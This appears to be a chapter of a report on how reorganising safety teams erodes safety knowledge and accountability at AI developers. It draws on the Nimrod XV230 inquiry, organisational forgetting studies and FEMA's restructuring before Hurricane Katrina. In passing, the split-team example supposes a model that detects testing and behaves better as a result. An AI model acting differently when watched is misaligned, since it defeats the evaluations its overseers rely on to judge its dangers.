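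Haddon-Cave found that Baber's other duties left him too little time for the safety case. His head of air vehicle was busy negotiating support contracts, so a relatively junior safety manager handled most of the work without enough oversight. Baber's superiors had little reason to worry. In June 2003 he reported to the airworthiness committee that the hazard log was progressing and that QinetiQ was the independent assessor, although the inquiry later found that the team had never properly appointed it. In February 2004 auditors praised the team's safety management system as "comprehensive and robust", and a September 2005 audit was also favourable. Audits in those years tended to concentrate on procedures, so a team could do well in them while misjudging a fire hazard.

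### How much the reorganisations contributed

The evidence that the ministry weakened its checks is strong, because it comes from dated decisions and the ministry's own documents. In January 2005, for example, its aviation safety centre reported that successive reorganisations had made responsibility for airworthiness "convoluted" and easy to misunderstand. The evidence that these changes damaged the safety case is weaker. It relies partly on testimony from Baber, who had an obvious interest in blaming the organisation. Haddon-Cave also had evidence from other witnesses about the pressure on team leaders, but he concluded only that organisational factors went "some way to explaining" the personal failures of Baber and his colleague.

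Several other causes contributed to the loss. British forces were fighting in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, which greatly increased the demand for Nimrods. The aircraft were also old. The ministry had planned to retire XV230's type in 2006, and XV230 would probably have been out of service by the day of the fire if the type's replacement had not been delayed. BAE Systems and QinetiQ, which were outside the organisation that the ministry was restructuring, also made serious errors.

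Budget cuts are especially hard to separate from reorganisation because the ministry reorganised largely to save money. Haddon-Cave later counted the two together as one of seven steps to the loss of XV230. He also thought it difficult to identify what each of the ten weakened protections had contributed, but had no doubt that together they had done serious damage. An AI developer that reorganises its safety teams while their budgets are growing would avoid some of the pressures on the Nimrod team, so the case cannot show how much harm to expect from reorganisation alone.

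The chapter covers only the Nimrod team in detail, although about 100 project teams went through the same upheaval. The argument against reorganisation would be much stronger if a comparison had shown that teams with more changes of manager produced worse safety cases. Investigators who start from an accident are also likely to notice the changes that look harmful in hindsight and miss those that did no harm elsewhere.

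All three design flaws were in place by about 1989, so the system that Haddon-Cave admired in the 1990s also failed to find the danger, which further complicates the comparison between the two decades. Keeping the Chief Engineer and the formal reviews might not have saved XV230. They would have had a better chance after 2001, when the safety case required someone to list each hazard and a demanding senior engineer could have asked why so many remained open.

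Critics think Haddon-Cave dated the decline wrongly. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an essay on a website that promotes David Hill's books about military airworthiness, traces the failures to a supply policy that the RAF developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. According to the essay, the organisations under the Chief Engineer continued the policy throughout the 1990s despite regular warnings from auditors, and Haddon-Cave disregarded the evidence of this without telling his readers. The essay also partly defends Baber, arguing that he should have inherited an up-to-date safety case from his predecessors and that he did more than they had by commissioning one.

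The essay summarises the earlier audits instead of quoting them, but some of Haddon-Cave's evidence supports the view that the decline in safety began earlier. In July 1998, before the reorganisations could have had much effect, a team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet reported that the fleet had too few people and that their experience was declining. Officials dismissed these concerns as "crew-room level" emotion. The ministry had faced cuts since the end of the Cold War, and the RAF began losing flight safety staff after a restructuring in 1996. Haddon-Cave probably made the 1990s look better than they were. The reorganisations after 2000 could still have made matters worse, and an organisation already short of experienced engineers was less able to cope with them.

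### The repairs and how they worked

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth gave the government's response in the Commons that December. The main remedy was another reorganisation, in which the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator for air safety across the armed forces. A three-star officer led it, so airworthiness once again had a senior advocate.

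The ministry also named duty holders at several levels, from the head of each service down to unit commanders. A duty holder is close to what an AI developer would call a risk owner. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, explain that duty holders must identify and assess the risks to life on their aircraft and show that these are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The ministry brought back the two-star tier and replaced the old letters of delegation with simpler letters of airworthiness authority. The new letters had to treat airworthiness as a separate responsibility and make clear that officers who delegate it remain responsible too. Each service appointed a chief air engineer, and engineers in airworthiness posts could contact the regulator without going through their superiors.

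Outside auditors checked the reforms in 2012. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* describes most of the structural changes as complete and reports that duty holders understood their letters. But the new authority had never been fully staffed, and its incident-report team had not been able to make full use of the data. The first surge of new regulations had also created a backlog of work for duty holders, who wanted a period of consolidation.

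At RAF Waddington, a front-line base in Lincolnshire, a researcher who had been an RAF engineer for 24 years interviewed 30 people by March 2011 and carried out another 21 interviews in 2016. Most participants thought the organisation had become safer, but few thought it was as safe as it should be. Across the RAF, staff submitted over 1,000 error reports in the year after the inquiry, compared with 10 in 2008, though a new reporting system probably accounts for some of the increase. Staff generally welcomed more oversight by engineers, but complained that checking had turned into paperwork and left little time to find out what might be going wrong.

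The duty holder system had a serious weakness at the RAF base studied, because the station commander was legally accountable for the risks of flying but had little or no control over who filled the key safety posts. Most people in those posts had to qualify after they started, some posts stood empty, and frequent moves eroded the station's institutional memory. Many staff had wearily come to expect constant reorganisation. The researcher studied only this base and had been involved in the reforms there, so the findings may not hold for the whole RAF.

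In September 2026, on the twentieth anniversary of the fire, DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, published *Remembering Nimrod XV230*. DE&S's director of engineering, Stephen Wilcock, warned that "significant resource challenges" must not distract staff from safety. Wilcock had worked with the staff at the Nimrods' home base after the accident. He appears to be the officer who became the base's chief engineer in 2007, when the RAF restored the post it had abolished two years earlier.

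## How safety knowledge is held and lost

The Ministry of Defence had a written log of the Nimrod's hazards, including the hot duct. The log did little good because nobody with enough time and engineering experience asked why so many entries remained open. The ministry also held safety knowledge outside its files, and the files were of little use without it.

### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

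In 1991, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson proposed an influential list of the places where an organisation holds knowledge: individual people, culture, procedures, the structure of roles and the physical workplace. The list leaves out internal files and databases, which matter a great deal to a software company. For a team that tests AI models, a more practical list is people, routines, roles, records and tools.

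Most of the team's knowledge is held in several of these forms at once. For example, drawing out everything a model can do requires a scaffold, which is a tool, and test settings, which belong in a record. But a tester may also have noticed that one family of models tends to stop too early on long hacking tasks, and that a short extra instruction fixes this. Only that tester knows the fix until someone writes it down or builds it into the scaffold. If the tester leaves first, the next model may score lower than it should on a test for dangerous capabilities, and the low score could be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

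Teams can write down the reasons for a safety threshold, but they often don't. Suppose a team treats a model's score of 60% on a biology test as alarming because novices helped by a model with that score completed a difficult laboratory step in a trial. Staff can run the release process with only the number. But a successor who doesn't know about the trial can't work out what the new threshold should be when harder questions replace the old ones.

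False alarms are a third example. Staff who investigate alerts about a model's behaviour learn which patterns are harmless. They build some of this knowledge into the monitor's settings and a routine for sorting alerts, but much of it is known only to whoever was on call. A new team without this experience may spend weeks on alarms that its predecessors had already explained, or it may make the monitor less sensitive and miss a real problem.

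Roles preserve knowledge by requiring someone to use it. Officers who had to justify an aircraft's airworthiness to the RAF's Chief Engineer checked the state of their fleet beforehand. After the ministry abolished the Chief Engineer's post, the information still existed, but fewer people had a reason to look for it.

### Knowing who knows what

Psychologists use the term transactive memory for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. It lets members specialise, because each can rely on the others to remember the rest. Someone who tests a model's biology capabilities does not need to know how to keep the model from detecting the test, if they know which colleague solved that problem last year.

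In the 1990s, Richard Moreland, Linda Argote and colleagues taught students to assemble a radio. Groups that trained and worked together made fewer mistakes than groups whose members had trained separately. When the experimenters trained people in groups and then reshuffled them, the advantage disappeared. Everyone still had the same training, so the reshuffling had destroyed something that no individual held. The experiment is a close laboratory equivalent of a restructuring in which nobody leaves, although assembling a radio is a small task and the students had known each other only briefly.

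Splitting a team can separate more than half of its pairs of colleagues. A team of twelve contains 66 possible pairs. If the company sends the six biology testers to one department and the six hacking testers to another, 30 pairs still share a unit and 36 do not. Each of those 36 pairs joins a biology tester and a hacking tester, so the split cuts the links through which each group learns about the other's subject. The testers can still call each other, and in a small company they probably will for a while, but new recruits won't know whom to call.

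Hamblin and Plimmer (2023), in *Instability in New Zealand's Public Sector*, argue that enthusiasm for repeated restructuring rests on the mistaken belief that managers can move skills and teams around at will. In their view, much of the work depends on informal relationships that organisation charts don't show. They cite earlier research linking frequent change to lost networks, lower trust and higher staff turnover, all of which erode organisational memory. They counted changes of structure, leadership and priorities at 36 public bodies but did not measure organisational memory, so their article is better evidence of how restructuring erodes memory than of how much is lost.

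### What each kind of restructuring puts at risk

The table applies these distinctions to the five kinds of restructuring. Its entries on what each change disturbs first are inferences, because nobody has compared the five in practice.

| Change | What it disturbs first | Example from model testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving a team | Roles and routines, then tools that nobody maintains | Nobody adapts the scaffold to the next model |
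| Splitting a team | Knowledge of who knows what | Hacking testers find a better way to draw out a model's ability, and biology testers never hear of it |
| Merging it into a larger unit | Its own routines | Alerts enter a general queue, where staff don't know which patterns proved false |
| Changing its reporting line | The manager's background knowledge | The new manager sees a threshold without the argument behind it |
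| Replacing its head | One person's memory of past decisions | The new head can't say why the company accepted a borderline score |

Changing a reporting line looks the least harmful of the five, because the testers, their tools and their habits can all stay in place. Dissolving a team looks the most harmful, but the harm depends heavily on what happens to the staff. If they move to other jobs in the company, as the seven members of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did, former colleagues can still ask them questions. Records are missing from the middle column because reorganising does not in itself delete files. The usual problem is that a folder loses its owner, and after a year or two nobody can tell which version the company relied on.

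### How quickly knowledge fades

Economists who study forgetting in organisations usually start from one equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge at the end of period t, and q(t) is the experience it gains during that period, typically measured in units of work such as ships built. Lambda (λ) is the share of the old stock that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. If λ is 0.95 and the period is a month, it loses 5% of the old stock each month.

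Suppose a testing team has 100 units of knowledge, retains 95% of its stock each month (λ = 0.95) and gains 10 units a month. After one month it has 0.95 × 100 + 10 = 105 units, and after two it has 0.95 × 105 + 10 = 109.75. Growth slows as the stock gets larger, and stops at 200 units, where the monthly loss of 5% equals the monthly gain of 10. If the company dissolves the team at that point and all testing stops, q falls to zero. A year later, 200 × 0.95¹² = 108 units remain, or 54%.

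Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they assume that work goes faster when K is higher and find the value of λ that best fits the output record. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the yards' knowledge decayed by about 15% to 25% a month. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quotes those figures along with a later, much lower estimate of 3% to 6%.

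The lower estimate comes from Thompson (2007), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, which used primary records from the US National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more hours per ship, and a model without this control would attribute the extra hours to forgetting. Thompson concluded that the true rate of forgetting "may well be zero".

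A similar objection comes from the aircraft industry. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes work by the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who think researchers have overstated organisational forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. They thought simpler disruptions could explain the rise in costs.

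David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated what workers forgot from what was lost when they left, which shipyard data can't do. They studied ambulance companies in Mississippi, where state records identified the paramedic on every run. They analysed about 140,000 calls to injured patients between 2001 and 2005, using runs since 1991 to measure experience. They measured performance by the time from dispatch to hospital, adjusted for the type of injury, the location, the hour and many other factors. About 70% of a company's experience carried over from one quarter to the next, which leaves about 24% after a year.

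| Study | Estimated loss | Share left after a year without new experience |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | 15% to 25% a month | 14% to 3% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | 3% to 6% a month, possibly zero | 69% to 48%, possibly 100% |
| David and Brachet, ambulances | 30% a quarter | 24% |

The two Liberty ship estimates cover the same wartime yards, but one implies that a yard that stopped work for a year would have lost nearly everything it had learned, and the other that it may have lost nothing. Thompson had better data, so the lower figures deserve more weight, but an AI developer still couldn't plan around any number in the table.

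The ambulance study found that experience held by paramedics who stayed lost 23% of its value each quarter, while experience held by those who had left lost 63%. Suppose a company has 200 units of experience, half of it held by people who are about to leave. After a quarter without new runs, it would have 114 units, 77 from the stayers and 37 from the leavers, compared with 154 if everybody had stayed. After a year, it would have about 37 units, compared with 70 if everybody had stayed. David and Brachet attributed about 62% of forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills.

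They also found that rates of hiring and departure explained almost nothing once they compared each area with itself over time. Losing its best paramedic affects a company's turnover rate as much as losing a beginner. Counts of departures from AI safety teams also fail to distinguish experts from beginners.

Ambulance work differs from model testing in ways that could push the figures either up or down. A testing team can assign difficult work to the right people, but an ambulance company can't easily do this because dispatchers send the closest crew. Speed also fades faster than accuracy, and accuracy matters more when testing a model for dangers. Evidence on quality is scarcer than evidence on speed. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains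 that suppliers had made through learning by doing, according to Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*. This loss is noticeable but much smaller than the near-total loss in the 1990 shipyard estimates.

David and Brachet point out that a company loses less by letting experienced people go when new technology has made their experience obsolete. Tricks for drawing out the abilities of a 2024 model may be useless by now, so the company may lose little when a tester leaves with them. The reasons for a threshold probably last longer, because they concern what an attacker would need to cause harm. A single λ for the whole team can't represent this difference.

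### Evidence from software defects

Research on software is closer to the work of an AI developer, and it examines mistakes instead of speed. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which binaries in Windows Vista, the compiled files that make up the program, would be prone to failure. Vista had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers. The researchers devised eight measures of the organisation behind the code, rather than of the code itself. One was the number of engineers who had worked on a binary and since left Microsoft. Another was how far down the hierarchy the binary's owner sat, where the owner was the manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits.

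The organisational measures predicted failures better than the usual technical measures, such as code complexity or the number of bugs found before release. They had higher precision (the share of flagged files that were failure-prone) and higher recall (the share of failure-prone files that were flagged).

The ownership measure shows how a restructuring could matter even if everyone stays. In an invented example, Nagappan and colleagues describe a file with 250 edits, 190 of them (76%) by the seven engineers under one manager. That manager is the owner because the team made at least three-quarters of the edits. Suppose the company then moves four of the seven to another department. If all seven had done similar amounts of work, neither group would have three-quarters of the edits, and ownership would pass to someone higher up who may never have touched the code. The researchers expected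 such a person to make worse decisions about risky repairs.

The Vista study measured Microsoft's structure rather than changes to it, so it does not test that prediction. Causation may also run the other way, since difficult files tend to attract engineers from all over a company. Audris Mockus studied organisational change directly in 2010, in a large telephone-switching project at Avaya. Aranda (2011) reports in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* that code engineers worked on close to an organisational change was more likely to produce defects that customers noticed. Recent departures raised the risk, but an influx of newcomers did not, perhaps because newcomers get simple tasks at first. The organisational measures explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though its technical complexity mattered more.

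*Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), It Will Never Work in Theory's entry on a 2016 paper by Peter Rigby and colleagues, suggests that people who leave take with them the knowledge of the decisions they made. Earlier research had found that people who inherit abandoned code work more slowly and make more mistakes.

The Avaya result may partly reflect the company's circumstances. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied Mockus's model to Google's Chrome browser and contrasted the two settings. Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing when Mockus studied it, and layoffs were common, so his "organisational change" probably came with fear and cost-cutting. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* reports a different result for newcomers, finding that work by people who had just arrived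 from outside lowered quality in five open-source projects.

The difference from Avaya may be due to the work each organisation gives its newcomers. The open-source study also counted moves between parts of the same project separately from arrivals and departures. Research on restructuring needs this distinction, but most of the literature doesn't make it.

### Changing people and changing roles

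In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most jobs at two research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to the Kansas City area. The agencies' duties stayed much the same, but many employees left rather than move. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that staff numbers and productivity had fallen at both agencies and then largely recovered within about two years. However, most of the staff were by then new and had less experience at the agencies than the people they replaced.

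After a restructuring, a testing team can return to its usual output before it regains the experience it lost. It may have filled its vacant posts and be publishing reports on time but still be unable to explain its predecessors' judgments. A manager who watches only headcount and deadlines will think the team has recovered.

Aircraft carriers are the best-known evidence that turnover need not be dangerous. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts published a study of flight operations on US Navy carriers in 1987. Aircraft take off and land within minutes of each other on a crowded deck, among fuel and weapons. Much of the crew is very young, and the Navy keeps moving people to new posts. Serious accidents are nonetheless rare for such hazardous work.

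The three researchers attributed this partly to constant training. Everyone aboard was either learning a job or teaching one, and long-serving petty officers passed on what the manuals omitted. Several people watched the same operation, so others usually noticed one person's inexperience. Rotation even helped, because people arriving from other ships brought good ideas.

The Navy does not redesign the deck crew's jobs every few months, so a new sailor steps into a post that others understand, with a known supervisor and an established handover. Restructuring, unlike ordinary turnover, changes the roles themselves and the arrangements through which newcomers learn them. The carriers show that an organisation can cope with heavy turnover when its roles are stable. They don't show that it would fail if the roles kept changing, because the researchers had no such ship to compare. Carriers also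 have thousands of crew and a training system ashore, while a safety team may have a dozen people, with only one who knows how the scaffold works.

James March's 1991 model gives a theoretical reason for welcoming some turnover. It represents reality as a list of statements, each true or false. Each member of an organisation holds beliefs about them, and the organisation has a "code" of official beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code, and the code gradually changes to match the members whose beliefs are more accurate. If members adopt the code too quickly, they all come to agree while some of it is still wrong, and learning stops.

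March then replaced some members at random with newcomers. The average newcomer knew less than the person who left, but moderate turnover could still improve the code, because newcomers disagreed with it and were sometimes right. When the facts changed over time, an organisation without turnover fell steadily further behind. AI developers face this situation because each generation of models can make old assumptions false. If a test assumes that a model can't work unattended for a week, a newcomer who asks why may do more good than a veteran who remembers when that was true.

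March's result depends on the organizational code surviving each departure, so that newcomers have something to learn from and correct. If a developer dissolves a team and nobody inherits its tests, thresholds and reasons, it loses part of the code as well. March's model doesn't include that kind of loss, so it supports rotating people through a testing team but not abolishing the team.

### Searching old records with AI

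AI developers could respond to much of this by arguing that their own models can read every old report, message and code change in minutes, so a new tester no longer needs to know which colleague to ask. The argument has merit, since such a tool could have counted the open hazards in the BAE Systems reports that QinetiQ never read. AI agents that run tests can also log each command, which preserves details that a human tester might never have written down.

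A search still can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If two testers agreed over lunch to ignore a kind of alert, the log shows only the changed setting, and a model asked to explain it may produce a plausible guess. Developers also restrict who can read their most dangerous findings, so a reorganisation can leave a new team without permission to see the old team's files. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* argues that, for technology in general, knowledge built into machines lasts longer than knowledge in people's heads, but people have to put it there and adapt it when circumstances change. The claim about adapting is less secure than it was, since AI agents now do some of that work.

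Using a search tool to find out why a threshold is set at 60% also requires a person, or an agent with standing instructions, whose job is to check it.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI search makes up for the loss of an experienced safety team. The evidence from shipyards, ambulances and software projects makes it plausible that AI developers lose safety knowledge when they reorganise, especially when experienced people leave, but no published study has measured how much.

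## Who answers for a risk after its team is split

After a company splits a team, it may be nobody's job to find out why a threshold was set at 60%. Responsibility means that a particular person must act before anything goes wrong, while accountability means that a person must explain what happened afterwards and face the consequences. A company can have one without the other. For example, a tester may be responsible for checking a safeguard but never have to answer to the board, while the chief executive who answers for an accident may never have heard of the safeguard that failed.

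### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejected both responses and asked instead whether each person had helped to cause the outcome and had acted freely and knowingly.

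*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) argues that holding only the organisation responsible means either blaming all its members equally or excusing them all. Political leaders who announce that they take full responsibility seldom suffer much for it, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else who contributed.

Thompson thought investigators could identify individuals more often if they described the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from an oil spill, but a few identifiable people skipped the usual precautions at the well. He also thought executives could not always plead ignorance. They don't have to foresee exactly which employee will neglect which procedure, but they should expect common kinds of failure and guard against them. Duties often get lost in reorganisations, so an executive who splits a safety team could hardly plead ignorance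 if that happened.

A disaster can do more harm than we could fairly blame on the people involved. Thompson therefore proposed naming specific people to watch over the organisation's structure and change it when necessary. If they neglected that duty, everyone would know whom to blame, even for a failure that many people contributed to. He accepted the irony that his solution to the problem of many hands "requires creating more hands". He called his case studies illustrative sketches, so they illustrate the proposal but aren't evidence that it works.

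### How a split loses track of a duty

In the earlier example, the team of twelve has six people who test models for biological dangers and six who test them for hacking. Before the split, the head is responsible for everything the team does, including work that nobody wrote down. The company then writes job descriptions for a head of biology and a head of hacking, and sends the two groups to different departments.

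When a team is split by subject, some work fits neither subject and neither new team inherits it. Suppose the head of the original team checked every few months whether the assumptions behind past safety reports still held. If neither new head's job description includes this task, it stops without anyone deciding to drop it, and nobody notices until an old assumption fails.

Other work belongs to both subjects, and each group leaves it to the other. For example, both groups need to know whether a model can detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. The hacking testers assume that the biology testers are still running that check, because they ran it last time, while the biology testers assume that the hacking testers are doing it. This gap is harder to spot than an abandoned task because each group can point to a capable team that ought to be doing the work.

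A danger may also span several subjects, so that each group does its job properly but nobody combines the findings. Suppose the hacking testers consider a model dangerous if it breaks into a well-defended test network in 50% of attempts, and the new model succeeds in 40%. A separate group tests self-improvement by giving the model a day to rewrite its own tools. That group considers a model dangerous if the model's success rate on a set of research tasks rises by half, and the new model's rate rises by 30%. Each group correctly reports that the model is below its threshold.

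An attacker could have the model spend that day rewriting its hacking tools instead. If the same improvement carried over, its success rate would be 40% × 1.3 = 52%, which is above the hacking threshold. Any improvement of more than 25% would be enough. Only a test could show whether the improvement carries over, but neither the hacking testers nor the self-improvement testers have a reason to propose one unless they know the other group's result.

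A manager above both groups could make the connection if the groups report scores as well as verdicts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reads all the results, can also ask for more tests. OpenAI requires its testers to use the best available tools, which makes the failure less likely if the hacking testers know that the model can build better ones. The failure is therefore avoidable after a split, but somebody has to think of a question that a single team might have come across by chance.

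The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. An abandoned check could create a void. The hacking example looks more like fragmentation, because each group can answer for its own score but not for the danger that the two scores create together. Investigators who checked only whether each group had done its job would find nothing wrong.

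### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The US government created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979, partly to put disaster preparation and response in one organisation, but separated them again in the 2000s. *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (Hogue and Bea, 2006), a history written for Congress, gives the dates, which matter for judging the effects of the separation.

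| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2003 | FEMA joins the new Department of Homeland Security |
| January 2004 | The department takes over some of FEMA's preparedness grants |
| 13 July 2005 | The department announces that it will remove most of FEMA's remaining preparedness work |
| 29 August 2005 | Hurricane Katrina strikes the Gulf coast |
| 1 October 2005 | The removal takes effect |

The first move had respectable reasons. Congress created the department after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 by merging 22 agencies. A commission had earlier recommended building such a body around FEMA to strengthen it, but the department soon began taking work away from FEMA. According to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report on Katrina, Secretary Tom Ridge and his aides thought that preparing for terrorism required expertise in law enforcement. Ridge overruled FEMA's director,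 Michael Brown, who had warned him that separating preparation from response could lead to "an ineffective and uncoordinated response".

Congress had also made FEMA responsible for merging the government's emergency plans into one. But the department first gave the job to the Transportation Security Administration, which is best known for airport security and relied on an outside contractor. After complaints about the draft, the department moved the work to staff in the secretary's office. FEMA would have to carry out a plan that others had written, and several of its new structures caused difficulties during Katrina.

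The change of priorities also affected local officials. Terry Ebbert, the director of homeland security in New Orleans, asked to use federal preparedness money to buy cheap aluminium boats for flood rescues, and officials refused. The department said that cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in a terrorist attack. Federal auditors partly supported this, finding that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities in the department's planning applied to both kinds of emergency.

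Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge in 2005, wanted one directorate to handle all preparedness, drawing on FEMA, the Coast Guard, intelligence units and others, so that a single unit could see all the risks together. The fire chiefs' association and some outside experts supported him. The state emergency directors opposed the change because it would separate planning for disasters from responding to them. Both sides had a point, since any structure that brings some duties together will divide others.

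Katrina arrived before Chertoff's change took effect, so the 2005 removal can't explain the failed response, but the earlier changes might. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on the storm, says 15% to 20% of the agency's posts were vacant. FEMA had asked for $100 million for catastrophe planning in the 2004 financial year, and the department refused. Brown testified that being part of the department had cost FEMA $77.9 million over three years, although the department's finance chief conceded only $25 million. In additional views in the Senate's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, supporters of an independent FEMA recalled witnesses who had sent requests up to the department and never learned whether anyone acted on them.

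Brown had an obvious interest in blaming the department, but he had given his warnings before the storm, and so had others. In April 2005 the president of the state emergency directors' association told Congress that "we will fail the way we are going" if another season like the last one came within five years. The storm came four months later. The House committee collected many such complaints from emergency managers. These complaints are good evidence that experienced people saw the danger, but weaker evidence of how much each change contributed.

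The Senate chapter gives strong reasons to doubt that the structure was the main cause. Brown and most of his immediate staff had little or no emergency experience when they joined FEMA, and he refused to work within the chain of command. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent and still responsible for preparedness. It then improved under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager who reorganised the agency himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* quotes the Senate committee's conclusion that independence "would do nothing to solve the key problems", such as weak leadership and a lack of resources. The reorganisations probably weakened an agency that was already weak, and they made it harder to tell who should have acted on a request.

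### The law that protected FEMA, and its limits

In 2006 Congress passed a law that reunited most of the functions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* (2007) dates the change to 31 March 2007 and explains that the law made FEMA a distinct entity within the department, exempt from the secretary's general power to reorganise. The law also let FEMA's head make recommendations directly to Congress after informing the secretary. Four preparedness units, including those for infrastructure protection and cybersecurity, stayed outside FEMA. According to FEMA's *Statement*, the grants office, the fire administration and the other returning units arrived on 1 April 2007.

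The law forbids the secretary to substantially reduce FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions (GovInfo, *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*). It also bars the department from permanently diverting FEMA's assets, functions or missions to another unit (FindLaw, *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*). The department may lend out staff if FEMA can still do its job. Few organisations have such strong protection against reorganisation.

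FEMA remained a distinct unit, but it was not stable. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, reported that FEMA lost 22% of its staff between January 2025 and June 2026, leaving 20,300 employees. A series of acting heads ran it until Cameron Hamilton took office in August 2026. Craig Fugate, a former head, said that someone in an acting role is "not in a position to bring new programs online". FEMA had withdrawn its strategic plan in 2025, and when federal auditors recommended a new one, the department replied that the work would wait for a permanent head. For more than a year, nobody at FEMA was in a position to do the basic job of setting its strategy.

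FEMA's future remains unsettled. *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026) reports that David Richardson, who tried to eliminate the agency while he led it in 2025, now says the administration has abandoned that aim. *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Hamilton issued a memorandum on FEMA's scope in September 2026 that essentially redefined "emergency management". *Last Chance* (Richardson, 2026) describes a leaked plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months and predicts that the plan will fail.

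The 2006 law mainly restrains the secretary, and it is disputed whether that law or any other forbids these changes. Grawert and Abazajian (2026) argue in *Administration’s Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities* that the cuts to staff and grants far exceed the president's authority. Congress could clarify the agency's role, but a House committee's 2025 reform bill had still not reached a floor vote in July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). An AI developer could keep a promise never to dissolve its safety team and still leave the team without a permanent head or enough people to run the tests.

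### One safety team, or safety owners inside research

A developer can have one separate team oversee all safety risks, or it can assign an owner for each safety subject within its research organisation. OpenAI has moved towards the second arrangement, citing its faster releases and the value of starting safety work earlier in a model's development.

There are good reasons to embed safety owners in the teams that train models, because this gives responsibility for a risk to people who can do something about it. A safety owner who works alongside the people training a model can see a worrying result the same day and get the training changed. A separate team may receive the model when it is nearly finished and everyone else is waiting to release it. Researchers may also come to treat danger as the separate team's problem.

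The main objection, which Constantin raised when reporting the change to OpenAI's Preparedness team, is that "no single team now holds the whole picture." Another is that safety duties can conflict with other duties. Thompson gave the example of the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It had to both promote and police drilling, and he thought promotion would probably have taken priority even without the agency's notorious corruption. The government responded by splitting the agency into three. A research leader who is also responsible for safety faces a similar conflict whenever a test threatens to delay a model.

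The example also counts against always preferring separate teams. Thompson pointed out that regulators who know an industry well tend to share the background and outlook of the people they regulate. Members of an AI developer's safety team are likely to have trained as AI researchers, know the model's builders and own shares in the company, so moving them to another department wouldn't make them independent.

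The comparison below is a judgment from these arguments, since nobody seems to have tested the two arrangements against each other at AI developers.

| Question | One separate team | Owners inside research |
|---|---|---|
| How early do testers see a problem? | Often late, unless they have access during training | Early |
| Can they get the training changed? | Only by persuading research managers | More easily |
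| Who combines findings across subjects? | The team's head | A manager or committee above the owners |
| How exposed are they to pressure to release? | Less, if the team reports outside research | More |
| What can the next reorganisation do? | Remove everything in one visible decision | Remove duties one at a time, with little notice |

A developer could reasonably have both risk owners inside research and a small group outside it that sees every score and can order further tests. OpenAI already has some of this, because its head of safety and its Safety Advisory Group both see all three subjects. But the head of safety reports to a vice president whose title covers both research and safety. The arrangement would be easier to defend if OpenAI named someone outside research whose job was to combine the findings.

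### The roles that frameworks name

The published frameworks name few people or posts. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies mainly on its Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy and, under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025, approved important decisions about models jointly with the chief executive. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to governance bodies but does not make an individual responsible for each risk.

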